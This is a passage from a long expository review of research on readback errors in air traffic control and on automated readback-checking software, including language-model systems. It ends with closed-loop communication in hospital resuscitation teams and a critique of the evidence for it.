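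Partial readbacks leave a similar gap. Pilots gave them in reply to 12% of en route clearances, 26% of approach clearances and 37% of tower messages. En route pilots made errors in 2% of partial readbacks and less than 1% of full ones, perhaps because pilots who leave something out often didn't catch all of it. Readbacks in approach control seem to have become more complete. Prinzo and colleagues found full readbacks to more than 82% of messages in recordings from 2003 and 2004, compared with 60% in the 1996 study. Fuller readbacks give controllers more to check, but they can also raise the measured error rate by revealing mistakes that "roger" would have hidden.

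Pilots leave things out of readbacks even where the rules are strictest. Chen and colleagues looked at 220 instructions to hold short of a runway, for which American controllers must always obtain a readback. Pilots read back 199 completely. Another 12 replies left out either the instruction or the runway, and 9 left out both. Controllers went back to the pilot in 5 of those 9 cases. An incomplete reply need not contain a wrong word, so a study that counts only wrong readbacks could miss all 21.

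The formula also treats every correct readback as a success, although a pilot can repeat the right words and still misunderstand them. It can also count slips of the tongue as misunderstandings. In the tower study, a controller told an aircraft that had just landed on runway 29 Right to cross 29 Left, and the pilot read back that he would cross 29 Right. Since the aircraft was coming off that runway, Cardosi judged that the pilot had misspoken and didn't count the error. The tapes seldom contain such a clear clue, so some of the errors in the table must also be slips by pilots who had understood the instruction.

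Few uncaught errors lead to danger, but the available estimate is rough. Chen and colleagues estimated that towers have one runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorisation, for every 163,000 wrong readbacks that controllers fail to correct. They assumed that pilots make one readback error an hour on each frequency, that each of about 500 towers has two frequencies and that controllers miss 40% of the errors. They compared the resulting number of missed errors with 129 incursions over six years, a total they had extrapolated from fewer cases.

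The estimate's weak point is the hourly rate, which is an average over all kinds of facility. Cardosi's tower tapes had 19 errors and 7 misses in 48 hours, or about 0.4 errors and 0.15 misses an hour. Using those rates for both frequencies gives about one incursion for every 59,000 missed errors. Even that probably understates the risk per miss, because it applies rates from busy and moderately busy hours to the whole day. If pilots make fewer errors at night, the same 129 incursions came from fewer misses, so each miss was more likely to lead to an incursion.

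All of these figures are also getting old. The most detailed counts of missed errors date from the 1990s, and the Kansas City recordings are now ten years old. Lennertz and colleagues made those recordings as a baseline and intended to repeat the analysis around 2020, about a year after datalink was due to start at the centre. Datalink would take over many of the frequency changes that produced most of the readback errors they found, leaving different kinds of errors on the voice channel. The share of errors that controllers catch could therefore change even if they listened just as well as before.

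## Why wrong readbacks are made and missed, and software that listens for them

Recordings of radio traffic capture wrong readbacks and controllers' failure to correct them, but they seldom show why either happened. Researchers have therefore turned to incident reports, in which pilots and controllers describe what they were doing and thinking at the time. In the 386 American reports that Cardosi and colleagues analysed, the most common factors were similar call signs (15% of reports), pilots' expectations (13%) and the controller's workload (11%).

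The Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory did two comparable studies for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Van Es (2004), in *Air-ground Communication Safety Study*, analysed 444 incidents from 2002 and 2003 that he considered relevant to Europe. Wever, van Es and Verbeek (2006), in *Air-Ground Communication Safety Study*, then analysed 535 incidents from 2004 and 2005 that European airlines and air traffic services had reported.

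### Long clearances and fast speech

A pilot has to remember a clearance until the controller stops talking, usually while flying the aircraft. Longer clearances are harder to remember. On Cardosi's en route tapes, clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the messages but 26% of the readback errors. From the study's totals, that works out to about 7 errors in some 140 long clearances, or 5%, compared with about 0.6% for shorter clearances.

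Tapes alone can't prove that long messages cause errors, because controllers may give long clearances when they are busy, and busy periods could cause errors in other ways. But Morrow and Rodvold also found the effect in a simulation where they controlled the messages. Pilots made more readback errors and asked for clarification more often when a message contained four pieces of information than when it was shorter.

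The effect is weaker at airports, on both the ground control frequency, which handles taxiing aircraft, and the tower frequency. Cardosi and colleagues think this is because pilots often know the airport. A pilot who knows the taxiways can probably reconstruct a route from part of it, but can't work out a forgotten altitude that way.

Cardosi and colleagues recommend no more than four instructions in one transmission, while van Es thinks more than two can be too many. Controllers find such limits hardest to keep on a crowded frequency, where they matter most. According to van Es, they tend to pack more into each message and then speak to the next aircraft without leaving a gap for the readback, so the pilot has more to remember and the controller can't check that he has it right.

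Fast speech has a similar effect. In a laboratory study, pilots heard the same controller give the same complex clearances at two speeds. They read back wrongly or asked for a repeat 5% of the time at 156 words a minute and 12% of the time at 210, which is somewhat faster than a newsreader speaks. Cardosi and colleagues cite these figures as a personal communication from the researcher, so they deserve less weight than a published result.

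Pilots who are not native speakers of English also find it hard to hear where one word ends and the next begins. The Volpe Center's *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, a study of 48 hours of tape from twelve American towers, advises controllers to pause briefly between words when speaking to foreign pilots. It also warns that restating "one zero thousand" as "ten thousand" may confuse pilots whose own language groups numbers differently.

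Incident reports offer little evidence of how much language matters. Van Es found language problems in 7 of his 444 incidents, a pilot's accent in 6 and a controller's accent in 4. Reporters may underreport these problems, since few people would think to name their own accent as a cause.

### Hearing the usual clearance

Pilots usually know roughly what a controller is about to say. This helps them understand a noisy transmission, but it also leads them to hear the clearance they expected instead of the one they received. Of the American reports that cited a pilot's expectation, 36% described an aircraft that wrongly entered a runway or its immediate surroundings.

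In one incident report, an approach controller told a crew to expect runway 18 Right, and the crew also knew of recent construction on 18 Left. The next controller apparently cleared them for 18 Left, but the captain read back 18 Right, and the pilot who wrote the report mentions no correction. The tower then cleared them to land on 18 Right and told them about the mix-up only after they had touched down. The whole crew had been wearing headsets and had heard the wrong runway. Having a second pilot listen gives little protection when both pilots expect the same thing.

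Expectation is particularly harmful when it also leads the pilot to skip the readback. In 29% of the American errors in which a pilot gave no readback, the pilot had heard what he expected and then acted on it. Many of these pilots felt too sure to confirm. In other reports, one pilot doubted what the other had heard, but the crew still acknowledged the clearance without repeating it. Cardosi and colleagues write that any readback is better than "a vote in the cockpit".

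Controllers are advised to stress any change from what they told the pilot to expect, for example by saying "clear to land runway 23 right, that's 23 right". An exchange that Chen and colleagues recorded at New York's Kennedy airport suggests that plain repetition may not be enough. A controller told a pilot to cross runway 31 Left, and the pilot read back 13 Left. The controller repeated the whole instruction, and the pilot read back 13 Left again. The pilot got it right only after the controller dropped the rest of the instruction and said the runway twice.

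### Clearances taken by the wrong aircraft

Two call signs can sound alike because two airlines use the same flight number, or because the numbers have similar-sounding digits or the same digits in a different order. A crew may then answer a clearance meant for the other flight. Of the 68 American reports in which the wrong aircraft accepted a clearance, 54% cited similar call signs. Similar call signs were also the most common factor in the European reports of wrong readbacks that the controller missed, at about 43% in the study by van Es and 37% in the one by Wever and colleagues.

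This error is hard to hear because every number in the readback may be correct. Only the call sign is wrong, and controllers are used to pilots who shorten or drop their call signs. If the right crew answers at the same moment, one transmission may also block the other, as happened to Merrell. Pilots have an informal custom that anyone who hears two transmissions collide says "blocked", and both parties try again.

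Controllers can warn crews that a similar call sign is on the frequency, but they did so in only one of the 56 American reports that involved similar call signs. One controller gave no warning because both pilots seemed aware of each other, and the two aircraft later came too close. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that when call signs are similar, pilots should say their own before and after the readback, which gives the controller two chances to notice a wrong one.

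### Why the controller lets it pass

Expectation affects the controller too. More than 99% of readbacks contain no error, so a controller who expects the next one to be correct is nearly always right. Cardosi and colleagues think this expectation is the basic reason controllers miss errors, and that most reporters don't mention it because it is too obvious.

The controller also has other work to do during the readback, such as planning the next transmission or resolving a conflict between two aircraft. One controller missed an error while briefing the colleague about to take over the position and listening to a supervisor. Cardosi and colleagues consider it futile to tell controllers not to be distracted, since the job consists of planning one action while carrying out another. They advise controllers to check the readback against the flight strip, as they would any other incoming information.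 Van Es adds that pilots can make the comparison easier by repeating items in the order the controller gave them.

Finding one error can draw attention away from another. During a training session in heavy traffic, a controller cleared an aircraft to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn right on leaving 3,000. The pilot read back "13" for the 10,000 and "2" for the 3,000. The controllers corrected the altitude for the turn but missed the error in the climb altitude.

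When noise on the radio obscures a word, a listener may hear the one they expect. Van Es includes an Australian case in which the readback passed between two controllers. A pilot had asked to fly at flight level 350, and the controller in Darwin told Brisbane. The Brisbane controllers thought they heard 390 and read back "three niner zero", but the signal faded on "niner" and the Darwin controller heard "five". Another aircraft was flying the same route in the opposite direction at 350. One crew became aware of the other aircraft in time to avoid it.

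A controller who hears only a buzz knows something is missing and can ask for it. In the Australian case, most of the readback arrived intact, but the one digit that differed was damaged.

When a controller does not correct a wrong readback, the crew can take the silence as agreement. In another case that van Es describes, an aircraft had landed on runway 16 Right in poor visibility, and the tower told the crew to hold short of the parallel runway, 16 Left. The first officer replied from habit, "cleared to cross". The captain had missed the instruction because a cockpit warning sounded at the same moment, and he accepted the readback because it was the usual one and the tower did not object. The controller and the supervisor had not heard the readback because a call about a towing operation was coming over the loudspeaker. The aircraft crossed, and another taking off on 16 Left cleared its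 tail by less than 100 feet.

The readback was wrong, and the tower was silent because nobody there had heard the mistake. The captain took both the readback and the silence as evidence.

### A correct readback of the wrong clearance

In a Type II hearback error, the controller gives the wrong clearance and the pilot reads it back as given. Cardosi and colleagues found 73 reports of this kind, 18% of the communication errors in their collection. Aircraft came too close together in 32% of them, close to the 35% for wrong readbacks that controllers missed.

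The mistake starts with a slip of the tongue. One controller cleared an aircraft to flight level 240, "thinking all the time I had said FL280". Another ordered a right turn when he meant left. Controllers remember what they meant to say rather than the words they used, so the readback is their first real chance to discover the slip. To catch it, the first controller had to notice "two four zero" while expecting a routine confirmation of 280.

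Van Es describes a slip made during a correction. A controller cleared an aircraft to descend to flight level 150, and the pilot read back 180. The controller caught the error but mistakenly said 130 when correcting it. The pilot repeated 130, and the controller did not correct it. Having just caught one error may have made the second readback seem safe.

Checking the readback against written notes helps if the notes record what the controller meant. In one American report, a controller cleared an aircraft to 14,000 feet when the clearance was for another flight of the same airline. He had also entered 14,000 in the wrong aircraft's data block, the label beside its symbol on the radar display, so comparing the readback with the label would not have revealed the mistake.

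Pilots can sometimes catch these errors, if the clearance makes no sense from the cockpit, but many wrong clearances are flyable. An analyst listening to the tapes hears an instruction and a matching readback, and can't know that the controller meant something else unless the controller later says so. Counts of uncaught errors from tape studies therefore leave out most errors of this type.

### Why the reports give causes and not rates

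Incident reports are a poor guide to how often errors occur and how often each cause is responsible. The Volpe Center calls them "a biased sample", and the bias is large enough to reverse a ranking. On the tapes, pilots were least likely to read back altitudes wrongly, but in the reports, altitudes made up 47% of the wrong readbacks that controllers missed. Altitude errors are reported more often because a wrong altitude brings an aircraft close to others, while a crew that dials a wrong frequency usually calls back.

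The same caution applies to similar call signs, which were the leading factor in the reports but coincided with only 6% of the miscommunications on the approach control tapes. That was the highest share in any of the American tape studies. Similar call signs may rarely cause miscommunication but have unusually bad effects when they do.

Very few errors reach a database. Van Es estimated from airline pilots' guesses that crews received 183 million clearances and instructions in the period he studied. That makes 2.4 reported incidents per million, and in 31% of them, or about 0.75 per million, the controller missed a wrong readback. The American tapes suggest between 800 and 3,400 such errors per million clearances. If European rates are similar, at most about one in a thousand of these errors was reported.

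People also choose what to report. American pilots who file a report gain limited immunity from penalties, which encourages them to report their own violations. Reports usually give one side's account from memory, and 76% of those in the American study came from pilots. Wever and colleagues asked airlines and air traffic services for examples of particular problems, including similar call signs, and these were cited in a third of the incidents they received. Some crews had reported similar call signs out of concern, though no confusion had occurred.

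In the two European studies, wrong readbacks that the controller missed fell from 31% of incidents to 10% in about two years. The drop is not good evidence of progress, because many missed errors could be among the 36% of incidents that Wever and colleagues put under "other" or the further 18% that had no problem type marked.

Figures for the overall role of bad communication vary even more. The Volpe Center cites a finding that communication problems contributed to more than 70% of the controller errors and pilot deviations in an FAA database. Van Es found communication problems between pilots and controllers in 1% of all reported incidents, or 23% of those that involved air traffic control. The abstract of a recent paper on checking software (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *SCOPE*) links wrong or incomplete readbacks to about 80% of aviation incidents, but its introduction traces this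 figure to a survey of miscommunication of every kind.

### From speech to an alert

Controllers miss readback errors mainly because they are busy or expect none. A computer could compare each readback with the instruction without either weakness. In 2017, Chen and colleagues built and tested the components of such a system for airport towers.

The system first turns each transmission into text. Suppose a controller says, "Heron 412, turn left heading two four zero, descend and maintain six thousand," and the pilot answers, "Left two four zero, down to five thousand, Heron 412." The system then extracts the call sign, commands and values from each text. It gets a heading of 240 and an altitude of 6,000 from the controller's text, and 240 and 5,000 from the pilot's. It pairs the two transmissions, compares the values and alerts the controller to the altitude mismatch. Errors can occur at any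 stage, from transcription to comparison.

A general English speech recognition model got 29% of controllers' words wrong over the radio and 61% of pilots' words. Training on 127 hours of air traffic recordings cut the error rates to 15% and 32%. The system did better on commands, which matter more than individual words. It fully recognised between 91% and 98% of controllers' commands, depending on the type, and between 80% and 92% of pilots'. Pilots were harder to recognise partly because they often say a value without the words that identify it.

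Call signs were the weakest part, with 79% correct for controllers and 63% for pilots. If these errors were independent, the system would get both call signs right in only about half of all exchanges. Chen and colleagues suggest pairing transmissions by timing rather than by call sign, since a pilot who spoke immediately after an instruction was the right one more than 99% of the time. But this method would fail when the wrong aircraft accepts a clearance.

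Software that compares a readback with the instruction needs rules about which differences matter. Chen and colleagues studied 150 exchanges with ground controllers at Kennedy airport and found only three in which the controller insisted on a better readback. Controllers accepted items in a different order, taxi instructions without the word "left" or "right", and "see ya" as the reply to a change of frequency. One pilot, told to follow another aircraft and cross a runway, said only that he would follow it to the runway beyond. The software would need a map of the airport to accept that reply.

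Ten retired controllers advised on the alert. They liked the idea of delaying it to give the controller time to correct the pilot first. They rejected a feature that would suggest what to say, because they felt it took too much of the decision away from the controller. They agreed that the alert needed a sound but not on whether the whole tower should hear it.

### Why most alerts would be false

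Chen and colleagues tried a simple rule on the 220 hold-short instructions described earlier, giving an alert if the readback lacked the words "hold short", the runway, or both. The rule flagged 19 of the 21 incomplete readbacks, a detection rate of 90%. It also flagged 18 of the 199 complete ones, a false alarm rate of 9%.

Almost half of the 37 alerts were false, although one readback in ten was faulty. Faults that matter are much rarer in ordinary traffic. The share of alerts that are true depends on three quantities:

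true share = (error rate × detection rate) ÷ (error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate)

With the en route error rate of 0.76% and the detection and false alarm rates from the hold-short test, 7% of alerts would be true. Catching every error would raise that share only to 8%, because correct readbacks far outnumber wrong ones and produce nearly all the alerts. For half of the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7%, a thirteenth of the rate in the test.

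Even that overstates the benefit, because controllers correct most errors themselves and an alert is useful only for an error the controller would have missed. The table applies the same detection and false alarm rates to the traffic on Cardosi's en route tapes and the approach control tapes. The calculation treats every clearance as if the pilot had read it back, and assumes the system stays silent whenever the controller makes the correction.

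| | En route | Approach control |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances per hour | 76 | 196 |
| False alarms per hour | 7 | 18 |
| Time between useful alerts | 17 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Useful share of alerts | 1 in 120 | 1 in 30 |

An en route controller could get a false alarm about every nine minutes for two full shifts before the system caught one error that mattered. Each false alarm also takes some of the attention that controllers were already short of. After so many false alarms, the controller would have good reason to ignore a useful alert.

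These rates are only a rough guide because they come from one type of instruction at one airport. With only 21 faulty readbacks, the true detection rate could be from about 70% to 99%. Chen and colleagues used an older recogniser because it was easy to work with. Early trials with neural networks gave fewer word errors, so a modern system should do better. Longer clearances would be harder, though, because the system can misrecognise any of the values in them.

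Looser rules would mean fewer alerts. If the system ignored readbacks that contained either "hold short" or the runway, and waited for the controller to ask about the rest, only 4 of the 21 faulty readbacks would call for an alert. But a pilot who repeats the runway without "hold short" may believe he can cross it, so whoever sets the rule has to decide which dangers the system will ignore. Deng and colleagues note that HAAWAII, a European project that compared instructions with readbacks in traffic over Iceland, faced the same trade-off between catching errors and tolerating false alarms.

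### What language models add

Deng and colleagues use a large language model to make the comparison. A small classifier, trained on 2,456 Chinese exchanges, first predicts whether a readback is correct, incorrect, incomplete or in non-standard wording, or whether the exchange is not a readback. The system then looks up similar exchanges with known answers and adds them to the large model's prompt. The large model identifies the purpose and values of each transmission, compares the transmissions and makes the final decision.

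Given four examples of each category, the system classified 91% of 1,140 test exchanges correctly, compared with 87% for the small classifier alone and 26% for hand-written matching rules. The large model helped most with incorrect readbacks, raising accuracy from 72% to 91%. These are the hardest to tell from correct readbacks because the two may differ by a single digit.

The result doesn't show how the system would do on the radio. It worked from transcripts that trained controllers had typed, so it faced none of the recognition errors that caused most of the trouble in 2017. The researchers couldn't collect enough real errors, so they made faulty readbacks by changing or removing parts of real correct ones, and pilots' own mistakes may be less tidy. Only 48% of the test exchanges were correct readbacks, compared with more than 99% on live radio. A program that called every readback correct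 would be more than 99% accurate in live use but catch no errors. Overall accuracy is therefore of little use to a controller, and the most important number is how often the system flags a correct readback.

Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, are more explicit about this limit. They built a set of 1,000 readbacks, 300 of them correct, and warn against using it to estimate how often errors occur on the radio or whether a system is ready for use. They aimed to give dangerous errors more weight than harmless ones, and forty controllers from China, Singapore and India rated how serious it would be to lose each kind of information.

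They first tested the idea on how well models understood real instructions. If a model reads "descend flight level 240" as 250, a weighted average still gives it 0.68 out of 1 because it got the call sign and the action right. Their score multiplies the parts together, so that one serious mistake brings the result down to 0.02. This score correlated better with controllers' judgements of the models' outputs than the usual one did (0.68 against 0.44). Models that looked reliable on conventional scores did much worse on it. Extra training that stressed the dangerous items narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

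One of the main measures for readbacks is how often a model rates an error as less dangerous than it is. A model could score perfectly on this by calling every readback extremely dangerous, which is the failure a controller would find hardest to tolerate. The score therefore needs to be read together with a second measure, whether each model recognises correct readbacks as correct.

None of these systems can detect a Type II error, because they can compare the readback only with what the controller said, not with what the controller meant. When Deng and colleagues' system finds a fault, it proposes a corrected readback by moving the call sign to the end of the controller's instruction. If the controller said 240 but meant 280, the proposed correction would also contain 240.

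Deng and colleagues justify automatic checking partly by two recent accidents, but catching the problems they describe would also take more than comparing words. They attribute the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Tokyo to a crew that mistook its place in the departure queue for permission to enter the runway. A crew could read back its place in the queue perfectly and still make that mistake. For the 2025 midair collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington, they point to incomplete information, which software can detect only if the crew's reply reveals what is missing. They also cite earlier work in which readback checking became more effective once it used data about the flights. Such data could show that an aircraft is moving towards a runway it has no permission to enter, whatever its crew read back.

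## Closed-loop communication in resuscitation teams

Hospitals have adopted the readback for resuscitation teams because the leader gives many orders in a few minutes and can't watch everyone at once. The leader does stand a few steps from the people who carry out the orders and can often watch them work, whereas an air traffic controller may be unable to tell from the tower whether a crew that has read back an instruction correctly is about to follow it correctly.

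Closed-loop communication became a core part of crisis resource management, a kind of team training that medicine modelled on airline crew training. Instructors teach it to cardiac arrest teams and to trauma teams, which hospitals page when a badly injured patient is on the way. A trauma team often has 7 to 12 members. In many hospitals they are the staff carrying the pager that day, so some may never have worked together.

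### An order in a crowded room

If the team leader acknowledges Anna's report, their exchange over the adrenaline has five messages: the order, the repetition, the verification, the report and the acknowledgement. Researchers disagree about how many of the five make a closed loop. Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues (2016), in *Trauma teams and time to early management*, require the first three. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* (2024), a study of Swedish trauma teams, accepts any two or more. Jacobsson, Härgestam and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible knowledge repertoires*, describe a loop in which the leader asks a team member a question about the patient, the member answers, and the leader confirms the answer.

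*Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* advises leaders to use names and, where possible, make eye contact. It also recommends a short briefing before the patient arrives, so that people know each other's names and roles. It compares closed-loop communication to WhatsApp, where symbols show that a message has been sent, delivered and opened, but only a reply shows that the other person has understood it.

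Controllers address each clearance to a call sign, but team leaders often give orders without naming anyone. Abd El-Shafy and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*, reviewed video of 89 children's trauma cases at an American hospital. The leaders gave 387 orders, 96% of them audible, but directed only 33% at a particular person. When an order isn't directed at anyone, everyone may assume that somebody else will carry it out, or two people may start on it.

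In the simulations described in *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training* (2024), communication loops broke down mainly because the medical student in charge did not say who should act or the nursing student did not answer. Some students shouted incomplete drug orders into the room.

In an emergency room, several conversations go on at once, and a nurse listening to one can miss an order in another without anyone noticing. An air traffic controller, by contrast, can usually hear when two transmissions collide. Two reviewers who watched recordings of 55 trauma cases in Toronto found parallel conversations in both mild and severe cases. Even though they could replay the video, they sometimes couldn't tell whether a team member had silently accepted a message or had never received it.

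Repeating information also interrupts the work. *Assessment of Non-Routine Events and Significant Physiological Disturbances during Emergency Department Evaluation* reports that, in the emergency care of children with head injuries, bedside staff often had to repeat their examination findings before the leader had them right. Each time, they had to stop what they were doing, which briefly delayed care. A pilot's hands are usually free to fly during a readback, but a nurse who turns to face the leader may have to let go of something.

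Team members can make up for some of this by looking. The leader can see from a nod, or a hand reaching for the right syringe, that someone has taken the order. Other members can see whether a chest tube is in or blood is running, whoever ordered it, and can speak up if not. Some trainers remove these visual cues to make people talk. *A Blindfolded Pediatric Trauma Simulation and Its Effect on Communication* (Lopez de Alda, Patel and colleagues, 2021) is a randomised study of whether blindfolding doctors in a simulated emergency improves their communication. In *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* (2025), a pilot trial in veterinary resuscitation training, only the leader wore a blindfold.

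In a hospital, the receiver also knows enough to question the order. *Human factors in resuscitation*, a review of simulator research, describes a simulated children's emergency with 125 drug orders. Of these, 21 did not specify the exact dose, and in nine cases the dose was wrong. The team intercepted five of the nine before anyone gave the drug. A faithful readback of a wrong dose matches the order, as in a controller's Type II error, but a nurse who knows the usual dose may notice the mistake while repeating it. If the order contains no dose, repeating it word for word does not supply one, so the nurse has to ask.

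### How often teams close the loop

*The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* gives the most detailed count of what trauma teams say. It analysed film of four real trauma cases and four simulated ones, recorded in 2017 and 2018 in the same emergency room at a 300-bed hospital in Norrköping, Sweden. Everything the staff said was transcribed and sorted by purpose, giving 2,476 utterances from the real cases and 1,728 from the simulations. A reply counted as a repetition only if it contained the information in the message, so "yes" was not enough.

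Some part of a closed loop accompanied 3.6% of utterances in the real cases (about 22 in an average case) and 7.7% in the simulations (about 33 in an average simulation).

The figures are low partly because the researchers divided by all utterances, and many utterances in an emergency room are questions, answers or remarks that call for no readback. The researchers also left out call-outs that got no reply, so the 3.6% does not show how many orders went unrepeated. But confirmations such as "yes" and "OK" were the most common type of utterance in the real cases, at 17%, and across both settings only about one in eleven of these confirmations belonged to a closed loop. The staff often acknowledged each other but seldom repeated what they had heard, much like pilots who answer "roger".

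In the real cases, loops accompanied 4.8% of the utterances about information and 2.0% of those about tasks, although the researchers had expected them mainly around tasks. On the radio, the controller sends most of the messages that need a readback. In a trauma team, other members give the leader much of the important information, so the leader has to repeat it, as when a nurse calls out a blood pressure.

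The researchers suspect that the simulated teams closed twice as many loops because people who know they are being observed, and perhaps judged on their communication, do more of what they think the observer wants. Cameras also filmed the real cases, with the staff's consent, but only the simulations had instructors in charge. The simulations were also built to force quick decisions, and staff in Toronto completed more loops in more severe cases, so the scenarios may account for some of the difference. With four teams on each side, one talkative leader could shift the result. The statistical test treated thousands of utterances as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

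Other researchers divide by call-outs or by orders, and their figures are higher.

| Source | Cases | What counted as a loop | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* | 4 real and 4 simulated trauma cases | Two or more linked messages, with the content repeated | 3.6% of utterances in real cases, 7.7% in simulations |
| Härgestam and colleagues | 16 simulated trauma cases | Message, acknowledgement and verification | 14% of call-outs |
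| Abd El-Shafy and colleagues | 89 real children's trauma cases | An order that the reviewers classed as closed-loop | 26% of the leader's orders |

The 26% is the closest equivalent of a pilot's readback rate, because it is a share of the instructions that a leader gave. It is far below the 71% of clearances that American en route pilots read back in full on Cardosi's tapes. None of these counts gives a catch rate, because none includes how often a repetition was wrong and whether the leader corrected it. *Team leader communication in ad hoc teams* (Aaberg, Johannesen and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on team leaders, cites the nearest figure, which is that teams never acknowledged or made up for 51% of the errors in children's trauma resuscitation. That figure covers errors of every kind, and most may have had nothing to do with a misheard word.

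### Faster tasks

Without data on how often closed-loop communication catches misunderstandings, most clinical researchers have studied speed. Abd El-Shafy and colleagues timed 387 orders, which took an average of 3.85 minutes to complete. Two reviewers independently classified the orders, and 101 were closed-loop. These were completed sooner than the others, with a hazard ratio of 3.6 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.3).

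A hazard ratio compares how likely something is to happen in the next moment, given that it hasn't happened yet. Here, an unfinished closed-loop order was 3.6 times as likely to be finished in the next moment as an unfinished open one. Abd El-Shafy and colleagues describe this as orders being completed "3.6 times sooner", but that is equivalent only if the chance of finishing in the next moment stays constant while the team works on the order, which is unlikely for a task like placing an intravenous line.

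The effect is large and the interval is fairly narrow, but the readback may not be why these orders were finished faster. Someone who answers an order has heard and accepted it, and is probably free to start. An order that gets no answer may have reached a team that was already busy and would have been slow to complete it regardless. Leaders may also communicate more carefully when they consider an order urgent, and the team would hurry to complete those orders anyway.

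Addressing a team member by name may matter as much as having them repeat the order. Leaders directed 126 orders at a particular person and closed the loop on 101, and a nurse is more likely to answer a leader who looks at her and uses her name. If the two practices mostly occurred together, the data can't easily show which one saves time. A hospital would want to know, because using a name takes only a second.

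The gain also varied with the type of order. Aaberg and colleagues report that closed-loop orders were faster for drugs, intravenous lines and laboratory tests, but not significantly so for intravenous fluids. A spoken check may add less for fluids because anyone can see the bag hanging beside the bed, or there may have been too few fluid orders to detect a difference.

Abd El-Shafy and colleagues state in their conclusion that closed-loop communication prevents medical errors, but the results they give are about time. An order can be carried out quickly but wrongly, and a readback that nobody checks would produce equally good times.

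### Faster decisions

In 2009 and 2010, Härgestam and colleagues filmed 16 teams of six in the emergency room of a teaching hospital in northern Sweden. Each team spent 15 minutes treating a patient simulator programmed to have severe blood loss, either from a bicycle handlebar injury to the abdomen or from a stab wound near the armpit. The researchers measured success by how soon the team decided to send the patient to surgery. Everyone wore a microphone, and the researchers counted call-outs and complete loops from the transcripts.

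Eight teams took between 239 and 770 seconds to decide. The other eight had not decided when the instructor stopped the exercise. In the final statistical model, each additional closed loop that the leader opened was associated with a higher chance of deciding (hazard ratio 3.88, interval 1.02 to 14.69). Call-outs from team members (0.82, interval 0.71 to 0.96) and loops that members opened (0.23, interval 0.08 to 0.71) were associated with a lower chance.

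Härgestam and colleagues conclude that the leader's closed-loop communication helps, while too much talk from everyone else may overload the team. This is plausible because when several people call out findings and orders at once, each expecting a reply and then a verification, the leader has to follow it all while trying to think. Air traffic controllers have the same problem on busy frequencies, which is why the FAA doesn't require full readbacks everywhere.

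This evidence is weak, however. The confidence interval for the leader's loops runs from almost no effect to a fifteenfold effect, and the result was barely statistically significant. The researchers started with about fifteen variables, including team members' sex, years of experience and courses taken, put six of them into a model and removed variables until three were left. Eight decisions are very few for choosing among so many variables, and another sixteen teams might well have produced a different three.

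The simple counts also show the opposite pattern. In the per-team figures, the eight teams that reached a decision closed about two loops on average, while the eight that didn't closed almost four. The two teams with the most loops, seven each, never reached a decision. The fastest team closed one loop and made nine call-outs, the fewest of any team. The leader's loops look helpful only after the model adjusts for how much the whole team talked.

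It is also unclear whether the count of members' loops includes the leader's own. Härgestam and colleagues call them loops initiated by team members in their conclusions but define the count as loops within the team in their methods. If it does include the leader's, one more loop from the leader raises both counts, and the two ratios nearly cancel out (3.88 × 0.23 = 0.89). On that reading, extra loops from the leader made almost no difference overall, and a faster decision was associated with the leader, rather than someone else, opening a given loop.

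Timing is another problem. If the researchers counted loops that a team closed after its decision, those loops can't have hastened it. If they stopped counting when the team decided, slow teams had up to 15 minutes to accumulate loops and the fastest had four. Either way, the count depends partly on how quickly the team worked. A team that doesn't know what is wrong with the patient also has more to ask and report, so uncertainty could cause both the talk and the delay.

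### Do closed loops make good teams?

Throughout the clinical research, the effect of closed loops is hard to separate from the effect of a team's skill. A well-trained leader who knows what to do next will probably give clear orders, use people's names and check the replies, and the team will probably work fast. Closed loops and good results would then occur together even if the loops contributed nothing. A skilled team may also need fewer loops, because everyone already knows the next step. Härgestam and colleagues make this point about their own measure, noting that a fully functional team has less need to communicate.

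It is hard to separate these possibilities through observation alone, and nearly all the evidence is observational. Aaberg and colleagues searched for quantitative research on whether team leaders' communication affects results in teams that hospitals assemble at short notice. They found eight studies, including the two above. All were observational, five used simulations, and the measures varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results. They conclude that leaders' communication has a significant impact on performance, though they also write that these limits prevent strong conclusions. Because the studies were observational, an association between communication and performance doesn't establish that one caused the other.

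Wolfgang and colleagues filmed 46 emergencies with children, and the leader made a structured call-out to the team in 63% of them. The leader asked the team to agree in 40% of the call-outs, but only 6% got any response. Teams whose leader made a call-out scored higher for teamwork, 42.3 against 40.0, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for some leaders appearing more than once. Some leaders may run good teams and also make call-outs, without the call-outs improving teamwork. But 46 cases may also be too few to show a small effect after this adjustment.

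Maiga and colleagues studied far more patients, 441 adults with very low blood pressure at 19 trauma centres. Teams with better communication scores moved the patient to the next phase of care sooner. The communication score covers several habits, including closing the loop, directing orders to specific people and passing critical messages through the leader, so how much closing the loop contributed is unknown. No part of the teamwork score was related to whether patients died in hospital. This is the only one of the eight studies that followed patients that far, and Aaberg and colleagues suggest that its size and design may be why it found no effect.

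Questionnaires are even weaker evidence. *Unravelling technical domain barriers and non-technical skill barriers among interprofessional teams* (2026), a survey about cardiac arrests in hospital, found that lack of closed-loop communication was one of the barriers that predicted poor scores for non-technical skills. Communication is itself a non-technical skill, so we would expect a team that communicates badly to score badly.

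Randomised trials could separate the effect of closed-loop communication from differences between the teams that use it, because chance would decide which teams learned it. The few that exist mostly test training. *Simulation in the Development of Non-Technical Skills in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review of simulation research, summarises one by Yun and colleagues (2024) in South Korea. They randomised 115 doctors and nurses on a life support course to either the usual course or the course plus training in standard communication tools. The groups did not differ significantly in how clearly they communicated in simulated cardiac arrests, but the trained group improved in decision-making and situational awareness.

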